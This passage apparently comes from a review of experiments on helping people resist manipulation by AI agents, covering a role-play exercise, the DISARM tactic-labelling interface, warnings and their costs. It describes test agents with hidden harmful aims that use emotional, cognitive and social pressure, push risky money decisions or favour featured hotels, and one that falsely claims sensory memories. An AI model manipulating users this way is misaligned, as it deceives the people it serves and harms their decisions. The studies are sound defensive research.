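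The 274 participants then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while favouring certain "featured" ones. Across the three, the exercise reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, so an agent that would normally persuade 50% of people would persuade about 37%. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), and participants knew that any payments were imaginary.

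The exercise reduced persuasion by both the charity and the agent with no cause, and the researchers acknowledge that it may build general resistance instead of discernment. The people who agreed to pay showed some signs of discernment. Those who had done the exercise gave more to the charity than the control group's payers did (an average of $72 compared with $63) and less to the other agent ($43 compared with $61). But these comparisons are weak evidence because they leave out everyone who refused.

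It is also unclear why the exercise worked. People rated their understanding of AI more highly afterwards, but this did not explain their resistance, and their trust in AI fell no more than the control group's. An organisation that chose between such courses by how much staff felt they had learned could easily pick the wrong one.

### Labelling each manipulative tactic

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tests DISARM, the interface with the most detailed warnings. The researchers asked 488 people to seek advice from an AI agent with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, which interrupted after the agent's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative and give a short tutorial. From then on, it put a small tag under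 each manipulative reply, showing whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, while people with DISARM moved 3.3. The DISARM group also rated the advice as more biased and the agent as less ethical. Like some other warnings, DISARM changed people's opinion of the agent more than their plans to follow its advice.

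The 78% reduction is the largest in these experiments, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The tags came from the agent's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply, and no outside program would have access to that plan. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. AI Watchdog's detector did much better, probably because its targets were more obvious, such as an AI claiming to remember the smell of bread.

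Every participant also met a harmful agent, so someone who ignored all its advice would have had a perfect result. Nobody knows how the tags would affect people's response to good advice. A helpful financial adviser may also mention an expert's opinion or sympathise with a client, and a tag that labels this as pressure could lead the client to reject a sensible suggestion. A fair test would include an honest agent whose replies sometimes receive tags by mistake.

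The tags may not have been necessary. No group received only the opening notice, and a general warning alone had a large effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Smith and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which part of DISARM produced the result.

In their messages, participants rarely responded to the tags by checking the agent's claims. They carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of messages, challenged the agent's motives in 4.6%, and asked for sources or proof in 1.1%. DISARM changed beliefs but prompted little of the checking that an evaluator would need to do, so it might work better if each tag linked to an independent source.

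### Costs, durability and the missing comparison

The four interventions produced effects on different scales and against different AI systems, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

| Intervention | Effect on persuasion | Recognition of tactics | Effect on truthful or harmless persuasion | Time required | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% less attitude change | Not reported | Not tested | About 15 seconds | None |
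| Dismissible prompts (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Steered choices fell from 72% to 54% | No clear change | Not reported | About 13 brief interruptions over two tasks | None |
| Role-playing a model's training (Fan and colleagues) | 42% lower odds of persuasion | Not measured directly | Also seemed to reduce charity donations | About 15 minutes, once | None |
| Tactic labels (Smith and colleagues) | Belief shift fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points | Advice rated more biased | Not tested | A short tutorial, then optional reading | None |

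All four take much less time than the formal techniques. For a team of 40, the role-playing exercise would take ten hours of staff time in total, while half a day of ACH training would take 20 working days. The ACH matrix also has to be filled in again for each new problem. Testing a typical AI conversation's claims against two hypotheses would mean filling in 74 cells, which would take 12 minutes at ten seconds a cell. A 15-second warning is worthwhile even if it prevents very few mistakes, provided that it doesn't also make people reject correct answers.

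The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the four studies followed up with participants, so nobody knows whether the people who resisted were still better off a month later. This may matter less for political attitudes, because AI's effect on them mostly fades on its own. If only two points of the effect remained after several months, a warning or pause that halved it would make a difference of about one point. Detecting that difference would take roughly 9,000 people per group if attitudes vary as much as beliefs did in the DISARM experiment.

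For evaluators, it matters more whether a warning still works on the hundredth conversation. Computer security research has found that people stop noticing repeated warnings, although varying a warning's appearance slows this down. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their notice could weaken in the same way. The effect of an exercise such as the role-play might last longer because people learn something from it, but they may forget that too. A company could quite easily test whether warnings keep working by warning a random half of its evaluators every day for a month and mixing in some AI answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

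No published experiment seems to compare a warning with ACH, a deception checklist or any other formal technique. The closest is AI Watchdog's comparison of prompts with and without a written reply, which tested extra effort but not a structured way of weighing evidence. A direct comparison should record people's decisions on right and wrong answers, as well as how many people open a source or test a claim. An evaluator who reads a warning and then spends ten minutes checking may well do better than one who spends the same time filling in a matrix from the AI's own text.
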